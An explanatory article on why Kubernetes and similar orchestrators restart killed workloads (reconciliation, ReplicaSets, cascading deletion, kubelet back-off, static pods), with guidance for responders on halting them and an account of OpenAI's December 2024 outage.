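# Why killed workloads come back under Kubernetes and similar orchestrators, and how to halt them

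## What is an orchestrator, and why does it restart things?

An orchestrator is software that keeps programs running on many machines. Its users describe what should run and how many copies. The orchestrator stores that description, repeatedly compares it with what is running, and corrects any difference. When a copy crashes or someone ends it on purpose, the orchestrator starts another because the number running no longer matches the description.

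The best-known orchestrator is Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most popular open-source platform for managing clusters of machines. Kubernetes runs both services that should stay up indefinitely and batch jobs that stop when their work is done. Both are workloads, a term for anything an orchestrator has instructions to run, whether on one machine or thousands. Each running copy of a workload is an instance.

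### The parts of a cluster

Kubernetes runs programs in containers. A container bundles a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine does this too, but each one includes a whole operating system. Containers are lighter because they share the operating system of the machine they run on, as Kubernetes' *Overview* explains.

A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes will start, and it consists of one or more containers. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the containers in a pod share storage and network resources and always run on the same machine. For example, a pod might hold a web server and a helper that copies the server's logs elsewhere. A node is a physical or virtual machine that runs pods. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a set of nodes plus a control plane, the group of services that manages them.

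Suppose an engineer wants to run three copies of a web server. She writes a short file that specifies the program and the number of copies, then submits it to the control plane with kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool.

1. The API server, the single entry point to the cluster's records, checks the request. It saves a Deployment object, which describes the application and the number of copies it should have, in the cluster's data store, etcd. No program has started yet.
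2. The Deployment controller responds to the new record by creating another, a ReplicaSet, which specifies three identical pods. This controller is one of a set that run together inside a program named kube-controller-manager.
3. The ReplicaSet controller counts the pods that belong to the set, finds none, and creates three Pod objects. These too are only records.
4. The scheduler picks out pods that have no node. It rules out the nodes that cannot take them, chooses the best of the rest, and records the choice.
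5. On each chosen node an agent, the kubelet, finds that it has a pod to run. It starts the containers by way of the container runtime, the software that actually runs them, and reports their condition to the API server.

Only the kubelet's step starts a program. The earlier steps only read and write records, and killing the web server on one node changes none of those records.

Ehira, Kotani and colleagues timed this chain on a test cluster of five virtual machines in *Monitoring Cascading Changes of Resources in the Kubernetes Control Plane* (2023). They created and deleted Deployments of 100, 200 and 400 pods, ten times each. Pods appeared at a steady rate regardless of the total, probably because the ReplicaSet controller limits its own speed, so 400 pods took roughly four times as long to create as 100. Deletion followed the same chain. Each pod carries a reference to its owner, the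 object a controller created it for, so when the ReplicaSet was deleted, its pods were deleted too.

### Desired and current state

The engineer's file describes an outcome, and Kubernetes keeps that description until somebody changes or deletes it. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares the mechanism that acts on the description to a thermostat. The temperature on the dial is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the dial setting. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating comes on. Anyone who wants the room to stay cold has to turn down the dial or disconnect the thermostat.

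Most Kubernetes objects have a "spec" field, which holds the desired state, and a "status" field, which holds the current state. The Kubernetes documentation describes an object as a "record of intent" and gives the example of a Deployment with three replicas. If one instance fails, the status no longer matches the spec, and the system starts a replacement. According to the Kubernetes page on self-healing, the kubelet restarts a failed container inside its pod, while controllers in the control plane replace whole pods.

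One pass of comparison and correction is called a reconciliation. The controller acts on what exists at that moment and needs no history. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (Burns, Grant and colleagues, 2016) says this makes the design robust, because a controller that crashes can restart and pick up where it left off. It also means that the controller responds the same way whatever the reason for a missing instance. If three pods should exist and only two do, it creates another, whether a faulty disk or a security team removed the third. The same logic applies to batch work. The desired state of a Job, the Kubernetes object for a task that ends, is a completed task, so the Job controller normally replaces any pod lost before then.

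When someone logs in to a server and starts a program by typing its name, no instruction to restart it is stored, so the program stays stopped once it ends. The Kubernetes command "kubectl create deployment" looks similar. The documentation classes it as imperative, meaning that it acts on the live system in a single step and without a file. But the command also writes a Deployment object into the store, so the instances it starts come back like any others. It leaves no audit trail, and the live object is the only record of the workload, so responders who search a company's configuration files will not find it.

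The desired state of a cluster is not a single document either. Each controller manages its own kind of object, and Liu and colleagues point out that the controllers have no agreed notion of a goal for the cluster as a whole. For this reason, "orchestration" is the wrong word according to the project's own documentation. In the technical sense, it means carrying out a fixed workflow, first A, then B, then C, whereas Kubernetes is a collection of independent loops that push the cluster from its current state towards the stored description. People still call Kubernetes an orchestrator, but the distinction matters in practice because a responder has no master script to interrupt.

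### Why Google built self-healing

Google developed the design because of the scale at which it operated. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa et al., 2015) describes the company's internal system, Borg, which ran hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. The median cell, Borg's term for a set of machines under one manager, had about 10,000 machines. Each engineer in charge looked after a few tens of thousands of machines.

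At that size, workloads stop routinely. Wilkes (2015), a co-author of the paper, said in the talk *Cluster management at Google with Borg* that more than ten task exits a day is normal for a service on 2,000 machines. (A task is roughly what Kubernetes users would call an instance.) At the same rate, a service on 10,000 machines would lose a task about every half hour. Nobody looking after that many machines could restart each stopped task by hand.

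Broken hardware explains only some of these losses. Verma and colleagues also count machines that staff shut down for maintenance, resource shortages, and preemption, in which Borg ends a low-priority task to make room for a more important one and then requeues it. So an orchestrator routinely kills instances and arranges for them to run again. Startup was fast even then, with a median of about 25 seconds from submitting a job to a running task, most of it spent installing the program's files.

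Borg replaced two older systems, one for services and one for batch jobs, and most of Kubernetes is recognisable in it. A central manager, the Borgmaster, kept five copies of the cell's state. A scheduler assigned tasks to machines, and an agent on each machine, the Borglet, started tasks and restarted those that failed. The paper also mentions "declarative desired-state representations", used so that a client that crashed halfway through a request could safely send it again.

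Google then developed Omega to give the software around Borg a cleaner structure. According to Burns and colleagues, Omega moved the cluster's state into a shared store that the parts of the control plane read and wrote directly. Kubernetes kept the shared store but put the API server in front of it, so every change to the stored state goes through the API server, which can check or refuse it. All three systems use a reconciliation loop. According to Wilkes, Borg's Borglet became the kubelet in Kubernetes, and its "alloc", a slice of a machine reserved for one or more tasks, became the pod.

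### The same pattern in other systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure apply the idea to whole virtual machines, which customers can run in groups of a set size. HashiCorp's Nomad and Amazon's Elastic Container Service (ECS) do much the same work as Kubernetes. Slurm allocates time on supercomputers and training clusters to queued jobs. On a single Linux machine, systemd starts and supervises background programs.

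| System | What it stores | What it restarts or replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Deployment | A pod template and a number of replicas | Failed containers and missing pods |
| AWS Auto Scaling group | A launch template and a desired capacity | Virtual machines that terminate or fail health checks |
| Google managed instance group | An instance template and a target size | Virtual machines that crash or disappear |
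| Azure scale set | A machine model and an instance count | Unhealthy virtual machines, if automatic repair is on |
| Nomad | A job specification with a count for each task group | Failed tasks, on the same machine or another |
| Amazon ECS service | A task definition and a desired count | Tasks that stop or fail |
| Slurm | A queue of submitted jobs | Jobs that lose a node, if the settings permit requeueing |
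| systemd | A unit file, which may include a restart rule | A process that exits, if the rule covers that kind of exit |

These systems can also be layered. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a node may run systemd to supervise its local components. The node may also be a virtual machine in a cloud group. A single web server can then depend on three restart mechanisms, each with its own stored description.

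### Killing and halting

To kill an instance is to end it without changing the desired state. To halt a workload is to bring it to a state where no instance runs and no active controller will create one. If the engineer deletes one of her three pods, or all three at once, that is a kill, and Kubernetes will soon have three again. If she deletes the Deployment or sets its number of replicas to zero, the controllers remove the pods, and the workload is halted as long as no other program or person restores the old description.

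Repeatedly killing a Deployment's pods does not halt the workload. Liu and colleagues describe a fault on a five-node cluster in which a component called the descheduler kept evicting pods whose placement broke its rules. The Deployment controller kept creating replacements, and the scheduler kept placing them as before, so the cycle never ended. Using their verification tool, they found that three nodes and six pods were enough to produce it. Each component was following its configuration, and evicting pods could not change the number that the Deployment specified.

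In an emergency involving an AI system on such a cluster, responders who assume that killing a workload halts it may report that the system has stopped while its replacements are starting.

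## What happens, step by step, when one copy is killed?

Suppose a responder deletes the pod that runs one of the engineer's three web servers. The ReplicaSet controller is Kubernetes' main replica controller (a controller that keeps a set number of identical instances running). Within seconds, it brings the count back to three by creating a new pod from the template stored in the ReplicaSet, rather than reviving the old one. The new pod has a new name and may run on a different node. If the responder kills only the process inside the pod, the pod still exists and the kubelet restarts the container there, so the ReplicaSet controller has nothing to replace.

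### The ReplicaSet controller's loop

The controller never inspects a machine. It works from records that it gets through the API server. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUBEDIRECT*, describe a structure that Kubernetes controllers share:

1. The controller subscribes to changes in the objects it deals with, here ReplicaSets and pods. This subscription is a watch.
2. It keeps a local copy of those objects, the cache, and updates it as changes arrive.
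3. Event handlers, small pieces of code that run on each change, work out which ReplicaSet the change affects and put its name in a work queue.
4. A worker takes a name from the queue, looks up the ReplicaSet in the cache and compares desired with current state. If they differ, it writes a correction through the API server.

A queue entry contains only a name, not a record of what happened, so the worker has to count the pods again whether one has gone or five. It counts the pods listed in its cache. *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (Ansai, Okabe and Kotani, 2026) points out that a controller does not query the API server when it reads an object, so it treats anything missing from the cache as nonexistent.

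The worker uses labels and owner references to decide which pods to count. A label is a short tag on an object, such as "app: nginx". A ReplicaSet has a selector that lists the labels its pods must have, and the worker uses it to find candidates. The owner reference on each pod shows whether it already belongs to this ReplicaSet, according to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*. The worker leaves out pods that have finished or are shutting down.

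Tencent Cloud's developer site and InfoQ both reproduce parts of the source code. In outline, one pass looks like this:

```
sync(replicaset):
    pods    = active pods in the cache
    pods    = claim(pods)       # adopt matching orphans, release misfits
    missing = replicaset.spec.replicas - count(pods)

    if the cache shows the results of all earlier writes
       and nobody has asked to delete the replicaset:
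        if missing > 0:  create min(missing, 500) pods, in growing batches
        if missing < 0:  delete min(-missing, 500) pods

    write the current counts to replicaset.status
```

The first condition prevents double replacement. After the controller creates a pod, the new object takes a moment to reach the cache. A second pass before then would count two pods again and create another replacement. So the controller records how many creations it expects to see and holds off further changes until the watch has delivered them.

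The batches limit the damage when creation fails. The code's documentation on pkg.go.dev gives their sizes as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Kube controller manager(ReplicaSet)* (piwriw, 2024) explains that each batch must succeed before the next one starts, and an error ends the pass until a later retry. If the cluster refuses new pods because a team has used up its quota, the controller gets one refusal instead of hundreds. When creation works, nine batches are enough for 500 pods, the most that one pass will create.

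Replacing hundreds of pods still takes tens of seconds. Qi and colleagues found that controllers need only hundreds of milliseconds of that for their own logic and spend most of the rest passing objects to one another through the API server, which Kubernetes protects with rate limits. A responder who deletes several hundred pods at once may therefore see a nearly empty list for a while and think the deletion worked, although the controller has already started replacing the pods.

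### One deleted pod, write by write

Kubernetes' *Deployments* uses an example much like the engineer's, a Deployment named nginx-deployment with three replicas. Its ReplicaSet is named nginx-deployment-75675f5897, which ends in a hash of the pod template. Each of the three pods has that name plus a random ending (7ci7o, kzszj and qqcnn). If a responder deletes the first pod, the following happens.

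1. The API server writes a deletion time into the Pod object for 7ci7o, and the pod's displayed status changes to Terminating. Qi and colleagues note that this change is irreversible.
2. The API server passes the change to every program that is watching the pod. On the pod's node, the kubelet asks the container to stop and allows it a grace period, 30 seconds by default, before forcing it to end.
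3. In the ReplicaSet controller, an event handler follows the pod's owner reference to nginx-deployment-75675f5897 and puts that name in the work queue.
4. A worker counts two active pods against a desired three. It creates a fourth Pod object, with an owner reference to the ReplicaSet and a new random ending.
5. The scheduler writes the name of a node into the new Pod object.
6. The kubelet on that node starts the container and updates the pod's status, first to running and then to ready.
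7. Once the old container has stopped, the kubelet on the first node confirms it and the API server removes the Pod object for 7ci7o. This can happen before or after the new pod is ready.
8. The ReplicaSet controller updates the counts in the ReplicaSet's status and the Deployment controller updates the Deployment's. A user who lists Deployments sees 2/3 ready and then 3/3.

Nothing in this sequence writes to the spec of the Deployment or the ReplicaSet. The desired number is three throughout.

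The old and new pods can also overlap, so the total can exceed the desired number while pods are terminating, according to the Kubernetes documentation. During the grace period, the old web server may still be handling requests while its replacement starts. A responder who counts processes may therefore find four for up to half a minute after the kill. Since version 1.35, the ReplicaSet's status has included a count of terminating pods by default.

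Afterwards, the cluster looks much as it did before, apart from one unfamiliar pod name, but the event log records the replacement. In *The reconcile loop*, an iximiuz Labs exercise, students delete a pod from a three-replica Deployment, and a checker then looks for at least four "SuccessfulCreate" events, three from the original start and one from the replacement. A responder can look for the same extra event in a real incident.

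Removing one particular copy for good requires changing the desired number. The responder could lower it from three to two, but the controller then chooses which pod to delete. It starts with pods that have no node yet, then takes those with the lowest "deletion cost", a number that users can attach to a pod. Next come pods on crowded nodes, and then newer pods. Giving the suspect pod a low deletion cost before scaling down therefore makes it the likely choice, but Kubernetes applies this setting only on a best-effort basis.

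### Lost messages and restarts

The ReplicaSet controller responds to a deletion message by counting the pods. If the network loses messages, or the controller crashes before acting on one, the next count still shows the full shortfall. A controller that instead created one pod per deletion message would leave the workload an instance short indefinitely if either failure occurred. Engineers call the ReplicaSet controller's design level-triggered, in contrast to an edge-triggered design, which responds to the change itself.

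A controller also replaces pods that were deleted while it was down. According to Ansai and colleagues, a controller that starts up requests a complete list of its objects. The list comes with a revision number, which the data store increases with every change, and the controller then watches for changes after that number. If it finds two pods in the list and the desired number is three, it creates the missing one. Many clusters also run several copies of each controller. These elect a leader that does the work while the others stand by, so killing the active copy usually causes only a short delay.

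The count of expected creations and deletions is an exception because it depends on messages. A comment in the Kubernetes code, published as *package controller*, covers the case where the watch drops a deletion event that a controller is waiting for. Without a time limit, the controller could wait forever, so the code wakes it after a set interval.

The cache may also lag behind the cluster. *Garen* (2026), a paper from the company FriendliAI, analyses 51 bugs in Kubernetes controllers caused by inconsistent views of the cluster's state. Many remained unresolved, and maintainers often rejected fixes that would have broken existing behaviour or slowed the system down. Controllers therefore don't always behave as designed, but a responder can't rely on an unpredictable bug to halt a workload.

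### StatefulSets, DaemonSets and Jobs

Not every workload is a set of interchangeable web servers. Kubernetes has other workload objects, and their controllers replace killed pods by different rules.

| Object | What its controller checks | What replaces a killed pod |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, through a ReplicaSet | The number of active pods | A pod with a new name on any suitable node, without waiting for the old one to finish |
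| StatefulSet | Each pod in a numbered series, such as db-0 to db-2 | A pod with the same name and the same storage, once the old one has gone |
| DaemonSet | One pod on every eligible node | A new pod on the same node |
| Job | The number of successful completions | A pod that runs the task again, up to a limit on failures |

StatefulSets suit databases and other programs whose copies each keep their own data. A replacement pod takes the old pod's name, such as db-0, and two pods in the set can never share a name, so the controller waits until the old pod has shut down completely before creating the new one. By default it also starts pods in order, waiting for each to be ready before starting the next, so a StatefulSet takes longer than a Deployment to recover if someone kills all its pods. The data is usually still there, because the new db-0 attaches to the storage that the old one used.

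A DaemonSet runs a machine-level helper such as a log collector. Its controller indexes pods by node, as a copy of the source in NTUA Microlab's *daemon controller* shows. A DaemonSet has no desired number of copies that a responder can set to zero, so she has to delete it or change its placement rule so that no node qualifies. Adding a machine to the cluster can also start a new instance, even if nobody has changed the DaemonSet.

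Repeatedly killing a Job's pods can stop the Job. Its controller normally counts a deleted pod as a failure, and once failures exceed a limit, six by default, it marks the Job as failed and creates no more pods. However, the Job's author can raise the limit or exempt certain kinds of failure from it, and a program that created the Job may create another.

### Owners, orphans and cascading deletion

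A pod without an owner is an orphan. If its labels match a ReplicaSet's selector, the ReplicaSet controller adopts it by adding an owner reference. The source code in Google's *controller ref manager* also describes how the controller releases an owned pod when the pod's labels stop matching.

The effect of adoption depends on whether the loose pods or the ReplicaSet came first. In one example from the Kubernetes documentation, a user creates two loose pods with matching labels while a ReplicaSet of three is already running. The controller adopts both, which brings the total to five, and then terminates them to return to three. If the loose pods exist first, the controller adopts them and creates only one more. It does not compare adopted pods with its template, so pods in the same ReplicaSet can run different programs.

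A responder who wants to keep a suspicious pod for examination usually changes its labels so that it drops out of the ReplicaSet and receives no more traffic. The pod keeps running and the controller creates a replacement, so the cluster now has four instances of the program. The relabeled pod no longer has an owner, so deleting the Deployment later won't remove it, and the responder has to delete it separately.

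Deleting a Deployment normally removes everything below it. Another controller, the garbage collector, carries out this cascading deletion. According to *Anvil*, a 2024 paper on controller correctness by Sun, Ma and colleagues, the garbage collector deletes an object once all of its listed owners are gone. After the Deployment disappears, it therefore deletes the ReplicaSet and then the pods.

If the responder deletes only the ReplicaSet, its pods are deleted too, but the Deployment controller detects that the ReplicaSet is missing and creates a new one with three new pods. She has to start at the top of the ownership chain, which may be above the Deployment.

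Kubernetes offers three forms of deletion, and they leave the workload in different conditions:

- In background deletion, the default in kubectl, the API server removes the owner at once and the garbage collector removes its dependents afterwards. For a time the Deployment is absent from every list while its pods are still running.
- In foreground deletion, the owner remains visible, marked for deletion, until its dependents have gone. The mark also stops the ReplicaSet controller from creating replacements, because of the second condition in the pseudocode.
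- In orphan deletion, the owner goes and the dependents stay. An engineer might use this to rebuild a Deployment without interrupting the service.

If you orphan-delete a ReplicaSet that has no Deployment above it, its pods keep running, so the workload has not halted. No replica controller will replace the pods if they die. However, any new ReplicaSet with the same selector will adopt them and start replacing them.

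The delay in background deletion can cause bugs even in software designed for it. Sun and colleagues found one while building a controller for RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. A user could delete a RabbitMQ cluster and create a smaller one under the same name before the garbage collector had removed the old StatefulSet. The controller would then take over the old StatefulSet and shrink it, which it was never supposed to do because shrinking can lose data. Sun and colleagues fixed the bug by making the controller wait for the garbage collector. A responder who deletes a workload should likewise check that the pods are gone, not only the Deployment.

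### A formal guarantee and its assumptions

So far the claim that controllers correct every difference has rested on documentation and examples. Sun and colleagues set out to prove it for particular controllers. They call the property eventually stable reconciliation (ESR): if the desired state stops changing, the current state eventually matches it and stays matched. They write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

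```
∀d. □( □desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d) )
```

Here d describes a desired state. The predicate desire(d) is true when d is the description currently in force, and match(d) is true when the cluster's current state fits it. The symbol □ means "now and always from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later time", so ◇□match(d) means that from some moment onwards the state fits the description permanently. The condition □desire(d) is needed because a controller can never catch up with a description that keeps changing. The outer □ makes the guarantee hold from every point in the system's history, whatever happened before, and ∀d extends it to every description.

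In practice, controllers break this promise either by never reaching a match or by reaching one and then drifting away. In one bug pattern, a controller has to create a network service, then a configuration object, then a StatefulSet. If it crashes after the first step, it restarts, finds the service, treats that as a sign that the configuration object exists too, and never creates it. Earlier testing tools found 70 bugs in 16 popular controllers that kept the controller from ever reaching a match, 69% of all the bugs they detected.

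Anvil is a framework for writing a controller together with a machine-checked proof of ESR. Sun and colleagues used it for three operators, which are custom controllers that each manage one kind of application: ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit. Each took about two and a half person-months. They ran 854 crash tests on the three and found no bugs, which is good evidence that these operators recover after a restart. They did not prove ESR for the ReplicaSet controller, although it has the same basic design.

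The proof needs several assumptions:

- Every component eventually gets a turn. If an action remains possible, it eventually happens.
- The controller may crash, and its requests may fail, any number of times, but these faults eventually stop.
- Other controllers eventually stop interfering. For example, the StatefulSet controller cannot go on winning every race to update the same object.
- The model of Kubernetes is accurate, and the checking tools, the compiler and the operating system work correctly.

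The assumption about faults is unavoidable, because a controller that crashed during every pass would never finish one, and nobody could prove that it reaches the desired state. Sun and colleagues set no time limit, so "eventually" might mean a second or a week.

This guarantee doesn't cover someone who keeps killing pods. The modelled faults are controller crashes and failed requests, not pod deletions. The ZooKeeper proof also defines a match by the stored objects, such as a StatefulSet with the right number of replicas. A person could keep deleting every ZooKeeper pod without changing that number, and match(d) would remain true even when no ZooKeeper server was running. A guarantee about running instances would need a match defined by ready pods, pod deletion as another modelled fault, and an assumption that the deletions eventually stop.

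ESR can also help a responder because it covers every description, including one that specifies zero instances. A controller with this property will shut the workload down and keep it down until the description changes. But some controllers do not accept a description with zero instances. To protect data, the RabbitMQ controller that Sun and colleagues built rejects any reduction in replicas, so a responder could not scale the workload to zero and would have to delete the top-level object to halt it.

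### Illustration: killing the same copy again and again

Suppose that a responder runs a script that kills one instance of a Deployment every time it comes back. On average, the kill comes a time T after the instance has become ready, and a replacement is ready a time r after the kill. Each cycle then lasts T + r, and a copy is up for T of it:

```
share of time up = T / (T + r)
```

Only the averages matter over a long period, so the kills do not have to come at regular intervals. The ReplicaSet controller does not wait longer after each successive deletion, so r stays roughly constant.

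With T = 60 seconds and r = 5 seconds, as for a small web server, the copy is up 60/65 of the time, or 92%, even though the script kills it about 55 times an hour. If T is still 60 seconds but r = 600 seconds, as when each replacement must load a large AI model, the copy is up 60/660 of the time, or 9%.

The script becomes less effective as the number of copies grows. If it kills three slow-loading copies independently, at least one is up about a quarter of the time. With 100 copies, nine are up on average.

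Killing copies faster helps, but the speed required depends on r. To keep a copy up for less than 1% of the time, the script would have to kill a slow-loading copy within about six seconds of its becoming ready, and the web server within about a twentieth of a second. These figures leave out anything the program does before Kubernetes marks it as ready or during its grace period.

Repeated killing therefore suppresses a workload, sometimes heavily, but does not halt it, because the desired number of copies is still in the store. If the script doing the killing crashes or the responder's access expires, the web server is back in five seconds and the large model in ten minutes.

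## What keeps running if the control plane is switched off?

Switching off the control plane leaves almost every container running. The kubelet on each node still restarts containers that exit, and without the API server a responder can't use kubectl to stop them. The shutdown does stop Kubernetes from replacing lost pods on other nodes, which makes it a tempting shortcut for a responder who keeps deleting pods and seeing new ones appear.

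### One component at a time

The effect depends on which component the responder stops. The table also includes the kubelet and the container runtime, which run on every node rather than in the control plane.

| Switched off | What stops | What goes on | What is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller manager | Replacement of deleted pods | Running pods, container restarts | Scaling a Deployment, or removing its pods by deleting it |
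| Scheduler | Placement of new pods | Running pods, container restarts, creation of Pod objects | Starting a pod that has no node yet |
| API server | Work by controllers and the scheduler | Running pods, container restarts | Any change through kubectl, including deletion |
| etcd | The API server's reads and writes of stored state | Running pods, container restarts | The same as without the API server |
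| Kubelet on one node | Restarts and health checks there | Containers there, replacement on other nodes | Stopping that node's pods through the API server |
| Container runtime on one node | Starts and restarts there | Containers already running there | Stopping that node's containers by the usual commands |

Stopping only the controller manager comes closest to working. The ReplicaSet controller runs inside it, so a web server pod that the responder deletes stays deleted. The API server still accepts the deletion and the kubelet still carries it out. But the usual ways to stop a whole workload now fail without an error message. If she scales the Deployment to zero, the API server records the new number but no controller acts on it. If she deletes the Deployment, it disappears from the list, but its three web servers keep running because the garbage collector also runs in the controller manager.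 She has to delete the pods themselves.

Operators and other custom controllers can still create pods when the controller manager is stopped, because they are separate programs, often running in ordinary pods. Restarting the controller manager brings the missing pods back if the Deployment still specifies them. On managed services such as Google Kubernetes Engine, the provider runs the control plane, so customers can't switch off its individual components.

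When the scheduler is down, existing pods keep running and new ones stay pending, according to KubeDojo's training page *Module 5.3*. The ReplicaSet controller still creates records for replacement pods, but the pods don't start until the scheduler returns. If the responder deletes all three web servers, she finds three new pods marked Pending and no web server running. A pod whose description already names a node starts without the scheduler.

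If the API server goes down, the controllers and the scheduler stop working because they do all their work through it. According to Kubernetes' *Troubleshooting Clusters*, nobody can stop, update or start pods, but existing pods should continue to work normally unless they depend on the Kubernetes API. If etcd's data is lost, the API server cannot become healthy and the kubelets cannot reach it, but they keep running the same pods. Staff have to recover or recreate the stored state by hand before the API server can run again.

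Stopping the kubelet doesn't stop the containers either, because they don't run inside its process. This lets staff restart or upgrade the kubelet without interrupting them. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* recommends `kubectl drain` for stopping a node's pods, but that command needs a working API server.

If the control plane is still up, stopping a kubelet can increase the number of running copies. The node stops reporting, and after about five minutes Kubernetes evicts its pods and the replica controllers start new ones elsewhere. The stopped kubelet can't carry out the eviction, so the old containers keep running alongside their replacements, leaving the engineer with four web servers instead of three.

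Containers also keep running if the container runtime is stopped. The common runtime containerd gives each pod a small helper process that manages its containers, and this helper keeps running when containerd exits. The kubelet then cannot start or stop containers on the node, so a responder has to kill their processes through the operating system.

### How the kubelet restarts containers

The restart logic is entirely in the kubelet, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to shorten restart delays. A kubelet that already has a pod's description can therefore restart the pod's containers while the API server is down. The restart may still fail, for example if the pod's settings require downloading the program's files again and the server that holds them is unreachable.

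Each pod has a restart policy:

- "Always", the default, restarts a container whenever it exits. It is the only value that a Deployment allows.
- "OnFailure" restarts a container only if it exits with an error.
- "Never" leaves it stopped.

Jobs use the restart policy "OnFailure" or "Never". If a responder kills the container in a Job pod set to "Never", the kubelet does not restart it, and only the Job controller could create another pod. With the control plane off, the task stays stopped until the control plane returns.

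The pod's restart policy alone no longer determines which containers restart, though. Sidecar containers, helpers that run alongside the main program, always restart. Since version 1.35, Kubernetes has also by default allowed individual containers to have their own restart policies and rules. In one Kubernetes example, a container marked "Never" restarts anyway if it exits with code 42. Version 1.36 turned on a further rule by which one container's exit can restart every container in the pod, including those that had already finished. A responder who reads only the pod-level setting could wrongly expect a killed program to stay down.

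The kubelet also kills and restarts running containers that fail too many liveness probes. These are periodic health checks in which the kubelet runs a command inside the container or sends it a network request. If a responder suspends a web server, perhaps to examine its memory, the server cannot answer its probes, so the kubelet will replace the container with a fresh copy and the evidence in memory will be lost.

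### The crash back-off

If a container keeps exiting, the kubelet waits longer before each restart. Kubernetes calls this delay the back-off, and kubectl shows the status CrashLoopBackOff while it lasts. For the nth restart, the delay in seconds is:

```
delay(1) = 0
delay(n) = min(10 × 2^(n − 2), 300)    for n ≥ 2
```

The kubelet's restart delays are 0, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds for every later restart. If a container's policy is "Always", there is no limit on the number of restarts. Once the container has run for ten minutes without problems, the delay resets to zero.

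Real waits are somewhat longer than the formula gives because the kubelet checks its containers at intervals. KEP-4603 reproduces a log in which a container restarted after about 2, 16 and 26 seconds, when the formula gives 0, 10 and 20. KEP-4603 treats the immediate first restart as a bug because the advertised delay started at 10 seconds, but the current documentation describes it as normal.

More than 250 people have endorsed a request to change these defaults. The proposal mentions AI training, where one container waiting out a five-minute delay can hold up every other part of the job. The proposed delays would start at 1 second and be capped at 60 seconds. In version 1.37, which Kubernetes (2026) released on 26 August, the change is still experimental and off by default, according to the project's list of feature settings. The next version, 1.38, is due on 16 December 2026.

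Since Kubernetes 1.35, staff have been able to lower the cap on the restart delay for a particular node without turning on an experimental feature. *KEP-5593* allows a cap as low as one second and keeps the ten-minute reset. The default is still 300 seconds, but a responder counting on a long delay needs to check the kubelet's configuration on that node.

### Killing the process or deleting the pod

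The back-off applies to a container in a particular pod, and a new pod starts without it. Repeatedly ending a web server's process therefore triggers the restart delay, while repeatedly deleting its pod does not.

The earlier script deleted the web server's pod 60 seconds after each 5-second startup, which left the server up 92% of the time. If the script kills only the process inside the pod, the delay before each restart grows with each kill and reaches 300 seconds after about 13 minutes. From then on, the server is up for 60 seconds in every 365, or about 16% of the time.

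| How the script kills the web server | Share of time up |
|---|---|
| Deletes the pod after 60 seconds | 92% |
| Kills the process after 60 seconds, default cap | 16% |
| Kills the process after 60 seconds, cap of 2 seconds | 90% |
| Kills the process after 11 minutes, default cap | 99% |

Because of the reset, a server that goes more than ten minutes between kills comes back immediately every time, as the last row shows.

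A responder can also shorten the restart delay by accident. If she deletes a suspicious pod in CrashLoopBackOff, the ReplicaSet controller creates a new pod whose containers can start immediately. KEP-4603 mentions tools that delete pods in back-off on purpose to get a faster restart, and such a tool would undo the responder's slowdown. Restarting the kubelet also resets the delays, because the kubelet keeps them only in memory.

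With the control plane off, only the process can come back, and only on the same node. The back-off may make restarts rare, but the kubelet keeps trying. To keep the web server down on that node, the responder has to stop the kubelet first and then the container. She should stop the kubelet's service, because systemd usually restarts the kubelet if she only kills its process.

### Static pods

The kubelet runs a static pod from a file on its own node, usually in /etc/kubernetes/manifests, instead of from a record in the API server. Without needing a control plane, the kubelet reads this directory, starts the pods defined there and restarts their containers when they exit.

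When the API server is available, the kubelet creates a copy of each static pod there, called a mirror pod, so that kubectl can list it. If a responder deletes the mirror pod, the kubelet leaves the container running and recreates the mirror pod, because the static pod's manifest file is still on the node. To stop the pod, she has to remove that file, after which the kubelet shuts the pod down. The mirror pod's name ends with the node's name, so she can tell which node holds the file.

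The API server can't start from its own records, so many clusters run it, etcd, the scheduler and the controller manager as static pods. Exoscale's training exercise *APIServer* has students break an API server by logging in to its node and editing kube-apiserver.yaml.

Switching off the control plane therefore runs into the same self-healing as killing any other workload. If a responder kills the API server's process in such a cluster, the kubelet restarts it. Deleting its entry with kubectl has no lasting effect either. To keep it off, she has to move its manifest file away on every control-plane node.

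Static pods can run ordinary programs too. Anyone who can write to a node's static pod directory can start a workload that has no Deployment, keeps running if etcd is lost and restarts with the node. Deleting every workload object in the cluster would not stop it, so a responder who suspects such a workload has to inspect the files on each node.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI once lost most of its large control planes by accident. Its own account, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), describes an outage of more than four hours that affected all its services. OpenAI was running hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, and a new telemetry service, which collects measurements about the clusters, caused the outage.

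The new service made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API server, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. In clusters with thousands of nodes, the API servers could not keep up. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before without trouble, but the problem appeared only above a certain size. The company had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not the load it would put on the API servers.

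The containers that served users could keep running without the control plane, but they needed it to find one another. Programs in a cluster usually contact each other by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates each name into a network address. In OpenAI's clusters, that translation needed the API server. Each node kept a cache of recent answers, so services worked with old addresses at first, then failed as those answers expired over the next 20 minutes, while the rollout continued. Once the caches were empty, the extra DNS queries put even more load on the control plane.

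Mauskop (2024), an engineer at the hosting company Render, argues in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* that a few lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe, if OpenAI's setup resembled Render's.

Staff had identified the cause by 3:16 pm Pacific time, just as customers began to notice problems. They only had to remove the telemetry service, but that required the API servers, which were too overloaded to respond. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm.

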